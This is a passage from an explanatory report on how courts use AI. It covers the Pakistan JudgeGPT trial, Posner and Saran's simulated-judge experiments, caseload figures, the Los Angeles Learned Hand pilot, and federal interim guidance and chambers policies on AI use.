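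- 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 got only the general course.

Training led judges to use the tool much more. Those trained on it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who took only the general course. Trained judges also asked for more help improving and summarising text, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned tended to produce hallucinations.

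The researchers' main result is that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. They estimate an increase of 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year, in a district where about 20% of judges had the tool and the training.

That estimate is less certain than the results on use because Pakistan publishes case totals by district, not by judge. It therefore compares districts with many trained judges to districts with few, using one year of data after the first training course. The share of trained judges in a district probably depends partly on how many volunteered there, which was not random.

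The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If the trained 20% produced the whole increase, each of them resolved about 32% more cases, or about 36 extra a month, since participating judges decide 115 cases a month on average. But trained judges sent only about five prompts a week, or 22 a month, and one prompt can't plausibly resolve more than one extra case. Trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, or the districts may have differed in some other way. Mehmood and colleagues found little sign that districts with more trained judges were already improving faster than the others before 2024, so the effect may be real but smaller than 6.3%.

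The study found no sign that quality fell. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases dropped by less than 1%, but that drop isn't statistically significant under the strictest corrections. It will take years to see how many rulings higher courts reverse. A GPT model also compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73%.

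The model is therefore a fair substitute for a lawyer's impression of an opinion. But judges chose and submitted these opinions as coursework, and a well-written opinion can still misstate a case. Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) points out that the researchers don't report hallucination rates, which a cautious federal judge would most want to know.

The chat logs provide rare direct evidence on whether judges make the decisions themselves. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for explanations of law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had apparently decided the point already and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, they asked the tool to do something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order without much input. They made these requests despite a rule that humans decide, though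 they may have rejected many of the answers.

US federal judges might delegate less, because they have law clerks for this kind of work. They would probably also save less time than judges in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and where trial judges have little research or drafting support. Mehmood and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to courts in rich countries.

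### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how a language model would rule as a judge. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Each judge had received one of four versions of the file, which varied in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent and whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically.

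With this design, researchers can separate the influence of precedent from that of sympathy. A judge who cares only about precedent will change the ruling when the precedent changes but not when the defendant does, while a judge who cares only about sympathy will change it only when the defendant changes.

GPT-4o's rulings, like those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment, depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model rule more like the judges, but none worked.

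With 31 judges, each comparison is between groups of about 15 and 16. If opinion is evenly split, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 35 percentage points between groups of that size. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent on the judges, so it doesn't show that federal judges ignore precedent.

In a later experiment with a more technical question, participants played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. One version involved a firm rule, and the other involved a flexible standard that lets a judge weigh several considerations. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, while human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

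Posner doesn't consider the results a clear win for AI. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In the later experiment, any departure from the law counts as an error, but under a flexible standard a departure may be a legitimate use of discretion. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judgment rather than replicate it.

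A Washington Post column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that being swayed by sympathy shows either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". Which one it shows depends on what judges are for. Someone who wants like cases treated alike will object that a defendant's likeability has nothing to do with whether the lower court got the law right, while someone who thinks rules inevitably produce some unjust results will want a judge who notices them. The war crimes experiment supports the objection more than Posner's remarks suggest, because it varied how the file portrayed the defendant, which the law treats as irrelevant.

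In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen dispute the related idea that judges could use language models as objective evidence of what legal texts mean. Posner himself questions whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer. This matters even to a judge who wants only a draft, because checking the draft's reasoning may not reveal why the model favoured one side.

The judges in both experiments worked without AI, so neither experiment tests how judges work with it. The models also received a short, finished file, whereas in a real motion the two sides dispute the facts and the precedents, and someone has to work out which precedent governs before applying it.

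## Caseload pressure and court pilots

Judges and court officials who support AI often argue that courts have too many cases and too few people to handle them. The argument is stronger for busy state trial courts than for federal courts, where filings have grown far more slowly than one speaker reportedly claimed at a Stanford conference in April 2026. Several courts are trying AI tools, but none of those described here seems to have published figures on time saved or errors.

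### The Stanford panel and the San Diego poll

The panel met on 16 April 2026 at Stanford Law School's CodeX FutureLaw conference. Stanford Law School's *Beyond Efficiency* (2026) lists four speakers: Yvonne Campos, a judge of the San Diego County Superior Court; Erica Yew, who retired from the Santa Clara County court in January 2026; Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado; and Shlomo Klapper, who founded and runs Learned Hand, a company that sells an AI tool to courts. Klapper therefore has a direct commercial interest in how courts respond to their caseloads.

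Campos called state trial courts "the ERs of the legal profession" and said she can have from one to 130 cases in a day, according to Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026). In an eight-hour day, 130 cases would average less than four minutes each.

She had also asked her colleagues how they use AI. She estimated that 10% to 12% of the 135 judges and one commissioner on the bench replied, or about 14 to 16 people. Some use CoCounsel or Copilot to write orders, summarise testimony and research the law. Some use Claude to check the arithmetic on child support orders. Others use Gemini or ChatGPT for quick legal research because they don't have the ten minutes CoCounsel takes to answer.

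There were too few replies to show how common any of this is in San Diego. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that most of the judges were unwilling to discuss AI, and that several had tried it but given up after getting inaccurate information.

The complaint about CoCounsel shows how a heavy caseload can make AI riskier. Time pressure pushed some judges from a tool with a legal database to general-purpose chatbots. A judge who can't wait ten minutes for an answer is also unlikely to spend that long checking it. Using Claude for child support calculations is safer if someone has already done the calculation, because they only have to redo it if Claude's answer differs.

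Surden told the audience that over 60% of federal judges had used AI at least once, apparently citing the Northwestern survey. But federal judges have law clerks and much smaller dockets than Campos does, so their AI use is weak evidence of how state judges cope with 130 cases in a day.

### Invented citations and deepfakes

Yew expects invented citations to become less of a problem as AI tools become more specialised. That is plausible, since a tool with a good legal database can mostly avoid citing cases that don't exist. But tests of legal tools suggest that errors in describing real cases will persist longer, and public trackers of AI hallucinations did not show the problem fading by October 2026.

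She is much more pessimistic about deepfakes, AI-generated recordings or images that pass for real ones. She thinks they will become so good that having a human in charge is "almost going to be worthless". A lawyer with a rich client can hire an expert to examine a file's metadata, but a self-represented litigant may not know how to raise the issue or have the money for an expert. Yew suggested that courts work with universities to keep a list of experts judges can call on.

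The opposite problem arises when a party dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake. Yew also described what she called "bootstrapping," in which someone files a forged property title with a county recording office and the office certifies it as a public record. The forgery then reaches court as a document that judges normally trust, and the lawyers on both sides may not know that AI produced it.

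Her example from Alameda County is less alarming. Self-represented plaintiffs there repeatedly submitted a video of someone reciting an unavailable witness's words as if it were real testimony, and the judge found out and dismissed the case. This shows that people already try to use fake evidence, but successful fakes go unnoticed. Cite-checking and legal databases would not help a judge detect such fakes, because the false material is in the evidence, not the law.

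### Where the 346% comes from

According to Saxena, Klapper said that federal court filings had grown 346% since 2004 with no corresponding increase in judges. The claim about judges is right, but U.S. Courts' *Courts Need More Judgeships, Judge Tells Congress* (2025) gives 346% as the increase in civil cases pending for more than three years, not in filings. Either Klapper misspoke or Saxena misreported him.

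Filings have grown far less. The table compares the two measures for the federal district courts and gives more recent figures. The long-run filing figures come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil Cases Filed, Terminated, and Pending*, and the 2026 figures come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil cases pending over three years | 18,280 (March 2004) | 81,617 (March 2024) | +346% |
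| Civil cases filed in a year | 253,273 (fiscal 2005) | 303,563 (fiscal 2025) | +20% |
| Authorised judgeships | 678 (2005) | 677 (2025) | −1 |
| All filings, civil and criminal | 386,242 (year to June 2025) | 458,756 (year to June 2026) | +19% |
| Weighted filings per judgeship | 511 (year to June 2025) | 584 (year to June 2026) | +14% |

A backlog can grow much faster than filings. If a court receives 100 new cases every year and finishes 98, filings are flat but the backlog grows by two cases a year, and some unfinished cases get very old.

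The measured growth in civil filings also depends on which years are compared. Filings reached 470,581 in fiscal 2020, 86% more than in 2005. A single mass litigation over earplugs has dominated civil filings since fiscal 2020, according to the courts' 2025 year-end report, quoted in CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*. New earplug cases fell from 23,624 in fiscal 2024 to 15 in fiscal 2025. Total civil filings rose 4% in fiscal 2025, or 14% excluding the earplug cases.

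A major cause of the large increase since then is lawsuits by immigration detainees challenging their detention, which have no obvious connection to AI. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* shows that these lawsuits were up about 8,500% that month on a year earlier. TRAC, a research group that analyses government records, links the surge to the expansion of immigration detention and to lawyers' campaigns against it. Weighted filings, which give more weight to cases that normally take more of a judge's time, rose less than total filings, so the added cases probably needed less time than average.

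The federal courts are short of judges by their own measure. In 2023 the Judicial Conference asked Congress for 66 more district judgeships, almost 10% of the existing number. Filling vacancies has helped without new legislation. The average number of vacant district judgeships fell from about 65 in the year to June 2021 to about 22 in the year to June 2026 (calculated from the published months of vacancy), which gave the courts about 43 more sitting judges.

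The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, a state trial court, receives about 1.2 million cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, according to a press release from Learned Hand. That is about 2,000 cases each, roughly three times the 678 filings a year per federal district judgeship. The comparison is rough because state courts handle many small cases that take minutes, while one federal antitrust case can occupy a judge for years. Still, Campos can have 130 cases on her calendar in a day, and a federal district judge receives about that many new filings in ten weeks.

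### Los Angeles and Riverside test an AI clerk

In February 2026, Los Angeles began a year-long pilot of Learned Hand, an AI tool that summarises motions, researches law and drafts tentative rulings. California judges often issue tentative rulings before a hearing so that the lawyers can respond to them. Six civil judges and their research attorneys (staff lawyers who do much the same work as law clerks) have access to the tool, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk, and you won’t know* (2026). It runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the contract costs about $314,000.

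The tool can also imitate a judge's style from writing samples, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). A feature called Deep Verify compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites. If it works, it should catch many invented quotations and misdescribed cases, but not omissions.

Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing the tool, uses it for research. She said in *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that she might ask it for the controlling California authorities on a subject and then ask more specific questions.

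Court officials have described the pilot in ways that are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the tool is being tested on motions that judges have already decided, not on live cases. But David Slayton, the court's chief executive, said judges use it to help draft tentative rulings, which are written before a motion is decided. The contract allows testing on live cases, and the court would not say whether the parties know about it.

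With decided motions, the court could hide the judge's ruling from the tool, as Rodriguez did in his own test, and then compare the ruling with the tool's output. A mistake would harm nobody. Using live motions would let the court measure how much time the tool saves in ordinary work, but it couldn't tell what judges who had seen the AI's draft would have done without it.

Slayton said the court evaluates the tool every quarter, and a spokesperson said it has to meet the same expectations as law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Neither gave a pass mark or an error count. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but the company had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilot in May 2026. No later evaluation seems to have appeared by early December.

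The contract also allows the tool to be used on some criminal motions, including requests to exclude evidence and challenges to past convictions. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, considers these his "greatest concern" because a person's freedom may depend on them. He also told reporters that a recommended outcome, even one written by a human clerk, influences judges who haven't yet reached their own view. An anonymous Los Angeles judge made the same objection, saying the AI's tentative decision becomes a "reference point" even for a judge who rejects it.

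At a luncheon in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch said the tool could one day draft tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, according to one judge who was there. The Act lets people challenge convictions affected by racial bias. Slayton and Klapper denied that the court plans to use the tool this way, but a spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it. The pilot currently covers only civil cases.

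Riverside County is running a smaller test under a $10,000 agreement. Seven attorneys in civil and probate cases use Learned Hand mainly to draft research memos, and the court says they do not use it for tentative rulings. The court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, described the attorneys as "kicking the tires" and said the court has set no criteria for expansion. In an email to the court, Klapper proposed to start with one common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes." When he asked which work was the most painful, the court suggested criminal cases with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions. AI could save the most reading in those cases, but missing a page could also do the most harm.

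Most California courts have not gone this far. Of the 51 superior courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests, about a dozen said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

### Positive results without figures in Florida

Florida's 14th Circuit, a state trial court, is testing AI tools on old and active cases. Chief Judge Christopher Patterson said the court wants to know whether the tools are accurate and save time, and that "the preliminary results are very positive". He gave no figures, and the court doesn't seem to have published any since.

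Patterson asks the tool whether the law supports the claims in a filing and gets an answer such as "this is supported good law". The court could easily test the tool on old cases by counting how often its answers match what the judge or an appeals court decided. Judges' good impressions of the tool on active cases are weaker evidence, because they notice the time saved immediately but may not learn that the tool missed a relevant case until an appeal, if ever.

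The AI tool used by New Jersey's state courts grew from 11 pilot users in early 2025 to more than 2,000, Law360 reports. That growth suggests staff find the tool useful, but it isn't evidence that the tool is accurate.

### Federal appeals courts use AI in the clerk's office

The best-documented federal deployments involve much simpler work. Sidney Thomas, a Ninth Circuit judge who leads the federal courts' AI Task Force, described them to reporters in September 2026. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, gives the details.

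People without lawyers filed 49% of the Ninth Circuit's appeals in the previous year, many of them handwritten. The court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text, help that two judges in the Northwestern survey wanted. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against local procedural and technical rules.

If the software finds a defect, the clerk's office can tell the filer to correct the document and file it again. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, stressed that the AI does not decide to reject an appeal. A false alarm would still waste the filer's time, and a litigant without a lawyer might not realise the notice was wrong.

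These uses carry less risk than drafting a ruling because staff can check the output quickly. A clerk can confirm that a brief exceeds the page limit or compare a typed sentence with the handwriting. An error could still matter if the software drops the word "not" or misreads a date, so judges need to be able to see the original. Thomas said the transcription saves staff time, but neither he nor Sutton gave figures for time saved or error rates, though these uses would be the easiest to measure of all the deployments described here.

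### Time saved and new work created

Patterson says starting with an AI draft "always reduces the time" compared with starting from scratch. That is probably true of the time spent writing, but he gives no figure for the time spent checking the draft, and Rodriguez gives none for checking his chronologies.

The best measurement that includes checking is the 26% cut in review time in the Los Angeles default judgment trial. If a court saved that much on all of its work, the same staff could handle about 35% more cases:

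1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

If filings rose by more than 35%, the court would therefore be further behind than before. Real savings would probably be smaller, since most judicial work, unlike a default judgment, has no fixed list of requirements.

Klapper expects filings to grow because AI makes legal work cheaper and lets more people sue without a lawyer. "The system is drowning and the flood hasn't even started," he said, according to KFI AM 640. He proposes giving every judge and staff attorney an AI clerk. The pilot costs about $52,000 for each of the six judges. At that rate, equipping the nearly 600 judicial officers in Los Angeles would cost about $31 million a year, though such a large customer would surely pay less. The company has customers in ten states, according to Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*.

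His prediction could still be right despite his commercial interest. If people use AI to file more cases whether or not courts use it, a court that saves 26% of its time will be better off than one that saves none. But the prediction is a reason to doubt that AI will shorten the wait for a ruling, which is how most litigants would notice a more efficient court.

Courts are also making it easier to file. Yew told the Stanford audience that Florida has a multilingual AI chatbot that guides people without lawyers through court filings. Such a tool could bring in more cases but reduce the number with formal defects, so it could either increase or decrease the court's workload.

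An AI-written brief can also take more work to review than an ordinary one. In *Scroggins v. City of Shreveport*, a self-represented litigant's brief to the Fifth Circuit contained four fake citations and three that did not support the claim, according to a list in the Bar Association of the Fifth Federal Circuit's *Whats New in the Clerks Office* (2026). The litigant lost the appeal, but someone had to look up at least seven citations to find these errors.

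Penalties can discourage lawyers from filing such briefs, but some judges avoid imposing them. Campos, who reminded the Stanford audience of the California ruling against orders based on unchecked citations, has never sanctioned a lawyer, though she could have done so "a number of times". She feared that the lawyer would complain to the state commission that investigates judges. When a judge doesn't penalize an invented citation, the court and the other side bear the burden of finding it.

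The number of federal motions that have waited more than six months for a ruling is a better test than total filings of whether AI saves judges time, because AI drafts could speed up the writing of rulings. That number barely changed, from 9,645 in March 2025 (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Courts—Report on Civil Cases Pending More Than Three Years*) to 9,593 a year later (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Courts—Total Matters Pending*). This doesn't rule out time savings from AI, because more cases were coming in and most judges in the Northwestern survey used AI rarely or never. Even a large saving for the few who use it every day would barely affect a national total.

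## Official guidance and the rules judges set for their staff

When the Northwestern researchers surveyed federal judges in December 2025, no national rule governed how judges could use AI. Interim guidance had gone to every federal judge and court employee on 31 July 2025, but it was not binding. Each judge decided what clerks and interns could do with AI, and their decisions differed widely.

### The interim guidance of July 2025

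The courts have not published the guidance, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter of 21 October 2025 to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Robert Conrad, the office's director, sent the letter with Judge Neals's and Judge Wingate's explanations of their faulty rulings.

Conrad had set up the AI Task Force earlier in 2025, with judges, court executives, and IT and chambers staff from all types of federal court. The Task Force wrote the guidance, which went out about a week after the two judges withdrew those rulings.

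The left column below gives the main points from Conrad's summary, and the right column lists questions the summary doesn't answer. The full text may answer some of them.

| Advice | Left open |
|---|---|
| Don't delegate core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases | Whether drafting a ruling or weighing evidence is a core function |
| Use extreme caution, especially with novel legal questions | Which uses are acceptable on such questions |
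| Review and independently verify all AI output | How thoroughly, and who should do it |
| Anyone who uses AI, or approves its use, is accountable for the work | What happens after an error |
| Consider whether to disclose AI use, and to whom | Whether the parties are ever entitled to know |
| Courts should consider defining tasks for locally approved tools | Which tools and which tasks |

Conrad calls the contents of the guidance "suggestions" and "temporary guideposts", and MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* describes them as voluntary, so a judge doesn't break a rule simply by ignoring them. FedScoop, which covers government technology, led with the guidance allowing AI use. That is a fair reading, because Conrad wrote that the aim was to permit use and experimentation while protecting the integrity and independence of the courts.

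The warning about novel questions makes technical sense. If few courts have ruled on a point, a retrieval tool has little to find, and the language model is more likely to make up a plausible answer. The judge also has fewer decisions to check the answer against.

The phrase "core judicial functions" is harder to apply. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use* says that a judge who asks AI which party has the stronger argument has delegated something that should stay with the judge. But a judge could ask for the weaknesses in the plaintiff's case, then for those in the defendant's, and learn almost as much without asking who should win. Judge Rodriguez asks AI for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument, while Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell does not let AI evaluate evidence at all, and both could reasonably believe they are following the guidance.

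The advice to verify everything is clear but hard to follow literally, because finding what a summary leaves out requires reading the original. Most judges who use such summaries probably check the cited passages and accept the risk of omissions. As Conrad describes it, the guidance doesn't settle whether that is enough.

### What judges allow their staff to do

The researchers asked judges about their policies on AI use by people who work in their chambers. The numbers below are calculated from the percentages that Jaitley and colleagues published for the 108 judges who answered.

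| Policy for staff | Bankruptcy | Magistrate | District | Court of appeals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 (7.4%) |
| Permitted | 8 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 28 (25.9%) |
| Formally prohibited | 2 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 22 (20.4%) |
| No official policy | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 26 (24.1%) |
| Discouraged, or no staff | 9 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 24 (22.2%) |

The last row combines 19 judges (17.6%) who discourage AI without formally prohibiting it and five who have nobody working in their chambers.

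A third of the judges (33.3%) permit or encourage AI use, and slightly more (38.0%) prohibit or discourage it. Magistrate judges are the most likely to permit it (40%), but just over a quarter of them prohibit it, about the same share as district judges. Only two of the 30 bankruptcy judges prohibit it. If all three groups were equally likely to prohibit AI, chance would produce a gap that large between bankruptcy judges and the other two groups about 3% of the time. This result is only moderately convincing because the table allows many such comparisons, but it fits with bankruptcy judges' more frequent use of AI.

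The labels are a poor guide to how strict a judge is. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI allows it only inside Westlaw or Lexis, and only for summarising large amounts of material. Another who "formally prohibited" AI lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research, which the first judge apparently doesn't allow.

Other answers have similar exceptions:

- A judge who encourages AI has a firm policy against using it to generate orders, opinions or communications.
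- A judge who prohibits it would accept a birthday poem.
- A judge with no official policy does not allow staff to draft court documents or conduct legal analysis with AI.
- Among the judges who discourage AI, one permits it for summarising and transcribing hearings, while another wrote that chambers "absolutely" does not use it for research or drafting.

Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that the option "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous, and that "prohibited but no formal policy" would have been clearer. They also suggest that judges who chose the original wording could count as having no official policy, which would raise that share from 24.1% to 41.7%. But several of these judges clearly have rules that their staff know about, even though they lack a formal policy. That lack may matter, since an intern broke Neals's ban when it was only verbal.

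The comments are more consistent than the percentages. Many judges allow AI for finding a starting point or searching documents, but far fewer allow it for writing or reasoning. Several require staff to verify everything independently, as the interim guidance recommends. In one chambers, staff can be fired for citing a hallucinated case. One law clerk treats the tool like "an eager 1st year law grad".

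A few judges regulate the result instead of the tool. One lets staff and lawyers use AI, search Google or call a cousin, as long as the arguments are sound and the cases are real. This approach avoids having to define AI, but it works only if someone checks the result, and it doesn't keep confidential documents out of a public chatbot.

*Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) summarises a panel of three judges at a conference run by Everlaw, which sells AI software to lawyers. One of its conclusions is that practical guardrails in chambers work better than blanket bans. This seems plausible, since a clerk who knows which uses are allowed has less reason to hide them, but nobody seems to have compared error rates in chambers with and without a ban. As a vendor, Everlaw also has an interest in the answer.

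### Judges disagree about which tools are approved

In their survey comments, judges gave conflicting accounts of which AI tools the courts had approved. One wrote that approved tools were "basically nil" and used what was available through Westlaw. Another listed CoCounsel as permitted. A third had no access to AI through the district's administrators, and a fourth believed that judges could not yet use the AI features on Lexis or Westlaw, although Westlaw's AI research was the most widely used tool in the survey.

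These accounts could all be accurate. The interim guidance refers to "locally approved" tools, so a product could be approved in one district but not another. Some judges were also taking part in pilots that others had only heard about. But some respondents may have been mistaken about their own court's rules, or assumed a Westlaw feature was approved because it came with the subscription.

One judge banned generative AI in chambers until the testing was over and the Administrative Office had given "clear directions". This was more than four months after the interim guidance went out, so the judge either hadn't seen it or didn't consider it clear enough. The researchers did not ask judges whether they had read the guidance.

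The Task Force was considering an online site where courts could share their local rules, policies and uses of AI. A judge could at least use it to find out what a neighbouring district allows. Ho and Martin go further and propose a secure testing environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the most advanced models. Courts could also use it to run their own accuracy tests. Until they run such tests, a judge can't infer much about a tool's reliability from the fact that it is "approved".

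### Who was offered training

Of 108 judges, 42 (38.9%) recalled their court's administration offering AI training, and 31 of those 42 (73.8%) attended. Another 49 (45.4%) said the administration had provided none, and 17 (15.7%) weren't sure.

Jaitley and colleagues put this under the heading "AI training has not been offered to most judges", which is slightly stronger than the data support. If all 17 judges who were unsure had been offered training and forgotten, then a majority (59 of 108) would have been offered it. It is safer to say that most judges did not recall an offer.

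Seven of 42 district judges (16.7%) had attended AI training, compared with 12 of 30 magistrate judges (40.0%) and 11 of 30 bankruptcy judges (36.7%). Some district judges (23.8%) were unsure whether anyone had offered it. This matters because district judges issue many of the most important trial court rulings and supervise clerks who may already be using AI.

Jaitley and colleagues see an unmet demand for training. The high attendance rate supports this, although judges who wanted training were probably more likely to remember the offer. One judge commented, "We need training", and another called the judiciary "woefully behind" on safe protocols, tools and training. Linna, who runs such training, told Northwestern University that courts need to offer it to judges and analyse the benefits and risks of AI.

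The survey doesn't show what the training covered or whether it changed anything. An hour on writing prompts might increase use without reducing errors. Having judges look for mistakes in an AI-written memo would be more relevant to the advice to verify all output.

### Guidelines written by judges

In February 2025, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) offered more specific, unofficial guidelines for state and federal judges and their staff. Five judges, including Xavier Rodriguez and Scott Schlegel, wrote it with Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor. They met through an American Bar Association working group but wrote only on their own behalf.

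Their principles are close to those of the later interim guidance. They hold that only judges have judicial authority, that judges are responsible for everything issued in their name, and that a human must always verify AI output. Conrad described the interim guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions", which resembles their phrase "general, non-technical advice", so the Task Force probably knew their work.

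The guidelines are more specific about acceptable uses and list 14 of them. Judges may use generative AI to search and summarise depositions and briefs, build timelines, proofread draft opinions, make unofficial translations, and check whether the parties have misstated the law or left out relevant authority. They may also use it to draft "routine administrative orders".

The list does not include drafting a ruling on a disputed motion, but it isn't meant to be exhaustive, so the omission is not a ban. Two of its authors, Goddard and Rodriguez, have gone beyond the list by having AI draft orders or rulings.

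For legal research, Dixon and colleagues require that the tool "was trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities". Read literally, this is the wrong test for tools that retrieve legal sources from a database, which they presumably meant to include. The important questions for those tools are what the database contains and how well the search works.

They also advise judges to keep confidential material out of prompts unless they are reasonably confident that the tool will protect it, and to consider whether to keep or delete their prompt history. Deleting prompts protects unreleased decisions, but it also destroys the best evidence of how an error got into a ruling. Neals and Wingate could have given much fuller explanations if they had had the prompts.

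The authors advise "great caution" specifically for AI that helps decide whether to release someone before trial or what sentence to impose. They say judges using such a tool should know how its developers trained it and tested it for validity, reliability and bias.

### Should judges disclose AI use?

Under the interim guidance, judges should consider disclosure of AI use, but it is not required. It matters who is told, because disclosure can mean a clerk telling the judge or a judge telling the parties. One survey respondent permits AI only "with disclosure and permission". That kind of disclosure, to the judge, is hard to object to, since judges can't check AI work they don't know about.

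Disclosure to the parties is much more controversial. Dixon and colleagues make the best argument for it. They warn that a judge who gets information or analysis from AI may rely on material the parties have had no chance to rebut. They link this to the rule against ex parte communication, in which a judge discusses a case with one side while the other is absent. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot isn't a party, but the unfairness can be similar.

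Suppose the judge in an age discrimination case asks a chatbot whether "digital native" in a job advertisement usually means "young". The answer could influence the ruling even though neither side has addressed the question, and the employer can't correct a mistake in an answer it never sees. If the judge instead uses AI only to find every mention of the phrase in the depositions, both sides already have the material and can point out anything the judge misses.

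Disclosure could also help expose errors, because a losing party who knows that AI helped draft an order has more reason to check its citations. Disclosure would also let courts count AI-assisted orders, which they would have to do to estimate an error rate. Supporters can also argue that people have a right to know how a court reached its decision, particularly when their freedom is at stake.

Opponents can reply that judges don't disclose their law clerks' research, recommendations or drafts, and that the judge who signs the order is responsible for it either way. Unlike software, a clerk can answer for a draft, but supporters still have to explain why AI needs a separate rule.

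A definition would also be hard to write, because so much ordinary software now includes AI features. If the rule were broad, nearly every order would carry the same notice and readers would soon ignore it, but a narrow rule would leave judges guessing which features it covers.

Judges also have reason to fear the reaction if they disclose that they use AI. Rodriguez spoke openly about his use of it and drew a critical footnote from the appeals court. If a disclosure notice leads litigants to challenge every order that carries it, judges may avoid even useful, low-risk tools, or use them without saying so.

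A public disclosure rule would not have exposed the error in Neals's case either, because he did not know that his intern had used ChatGPT. Judges can disclose their staff's AI use only if staff tell them about it. Courts could start by requiring staff to do so, which would be easier than requiring public disclosure.

If AI gives a judge a fact or legal theory that neither side has raised and that might affect the outcome, the judge could be required to show it to both sides before ruling. Requiring judges to disclose this material, rather than the use of the tool, would meet the strongest argument for disclosure and avoid much of the definitional problem. But it would not help litigants find a misquotation in a signed order, so it would only partly answer the case for wider disclosure.

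### The Task Force's report in September 2026

The interim guidance was still the only national guidance on judges' own AI use in September 2026, when the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, met in Washington. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* lists AI misuse among the meeting's most prominent topics.

Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the Task Force, told reporters afterwards that its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues, according to InternetUA. The issues include information security, ethics training, costs, and the work of probation officers and public defenders. The Task Force had prepared 30 recommendations, one of which was the interim guidance. The courts do not seem to have published the other 29.

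Thomas expects the Task Force to present more recommendations within a year, which would then go to the Judicial Conference. If that takes until September 2027, the "temporary guideposts" will have been in place for more than two years. That is a long time for advice about a technology that changes every few months, but a detailed rule written in July 2025 might already be out of date, and general advice such as "verify all output" stays useful longer than a list of approved products.

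The bigger problem with the delay is that outsiders can't see what judges have been told. Publishing the interim guidance would take almost no effort and would let litigants compare a judge's conduct with it.

### Separate rules for lawyers and for evidence

News coverage of "AI rules for the courts" is often about rules for lawyers or evidence, most of which would not affect a judge who uses AI for research or drafting.

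| Rule or proposal | Whose conduct it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim guidance | Federal judges and court staff | In place, voluntary |
| A judge's chambers policy | That judge's staff | Set by each judge |
| Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules | Lawyers and self-represented litigants who sign filings | In force |
| Draft evidence Rule 707 | Parties who offer AI output as evidence | Revised, not adopted |
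| Draft evidence Rule 901(c) | Parties in disputes over suspected deepfakes | Held in reserve |

Lawyers face enforceable rules. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing represents that its claims rest on existing law or a non-frivolous argument for changing it, and a judge can impose penalties if that is false. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says judges can also use their contempt power or refer lawyers to state disciplinary authorities. Judges have these powers whether or not AI caused the problem. In October 2025, the committees responsible for the civil, criminal, appellate and bankruptcy rules had no proposals on AI pending.

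Rule 707 deals with evidence at trial. Under an existing rule, Rule 702, an expert witness who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable. The difficulty comes when no expert testifies. For example, a police officer might run a facial recognition program without knowing how it works and tell the jury that it found a match. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives another example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin: no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

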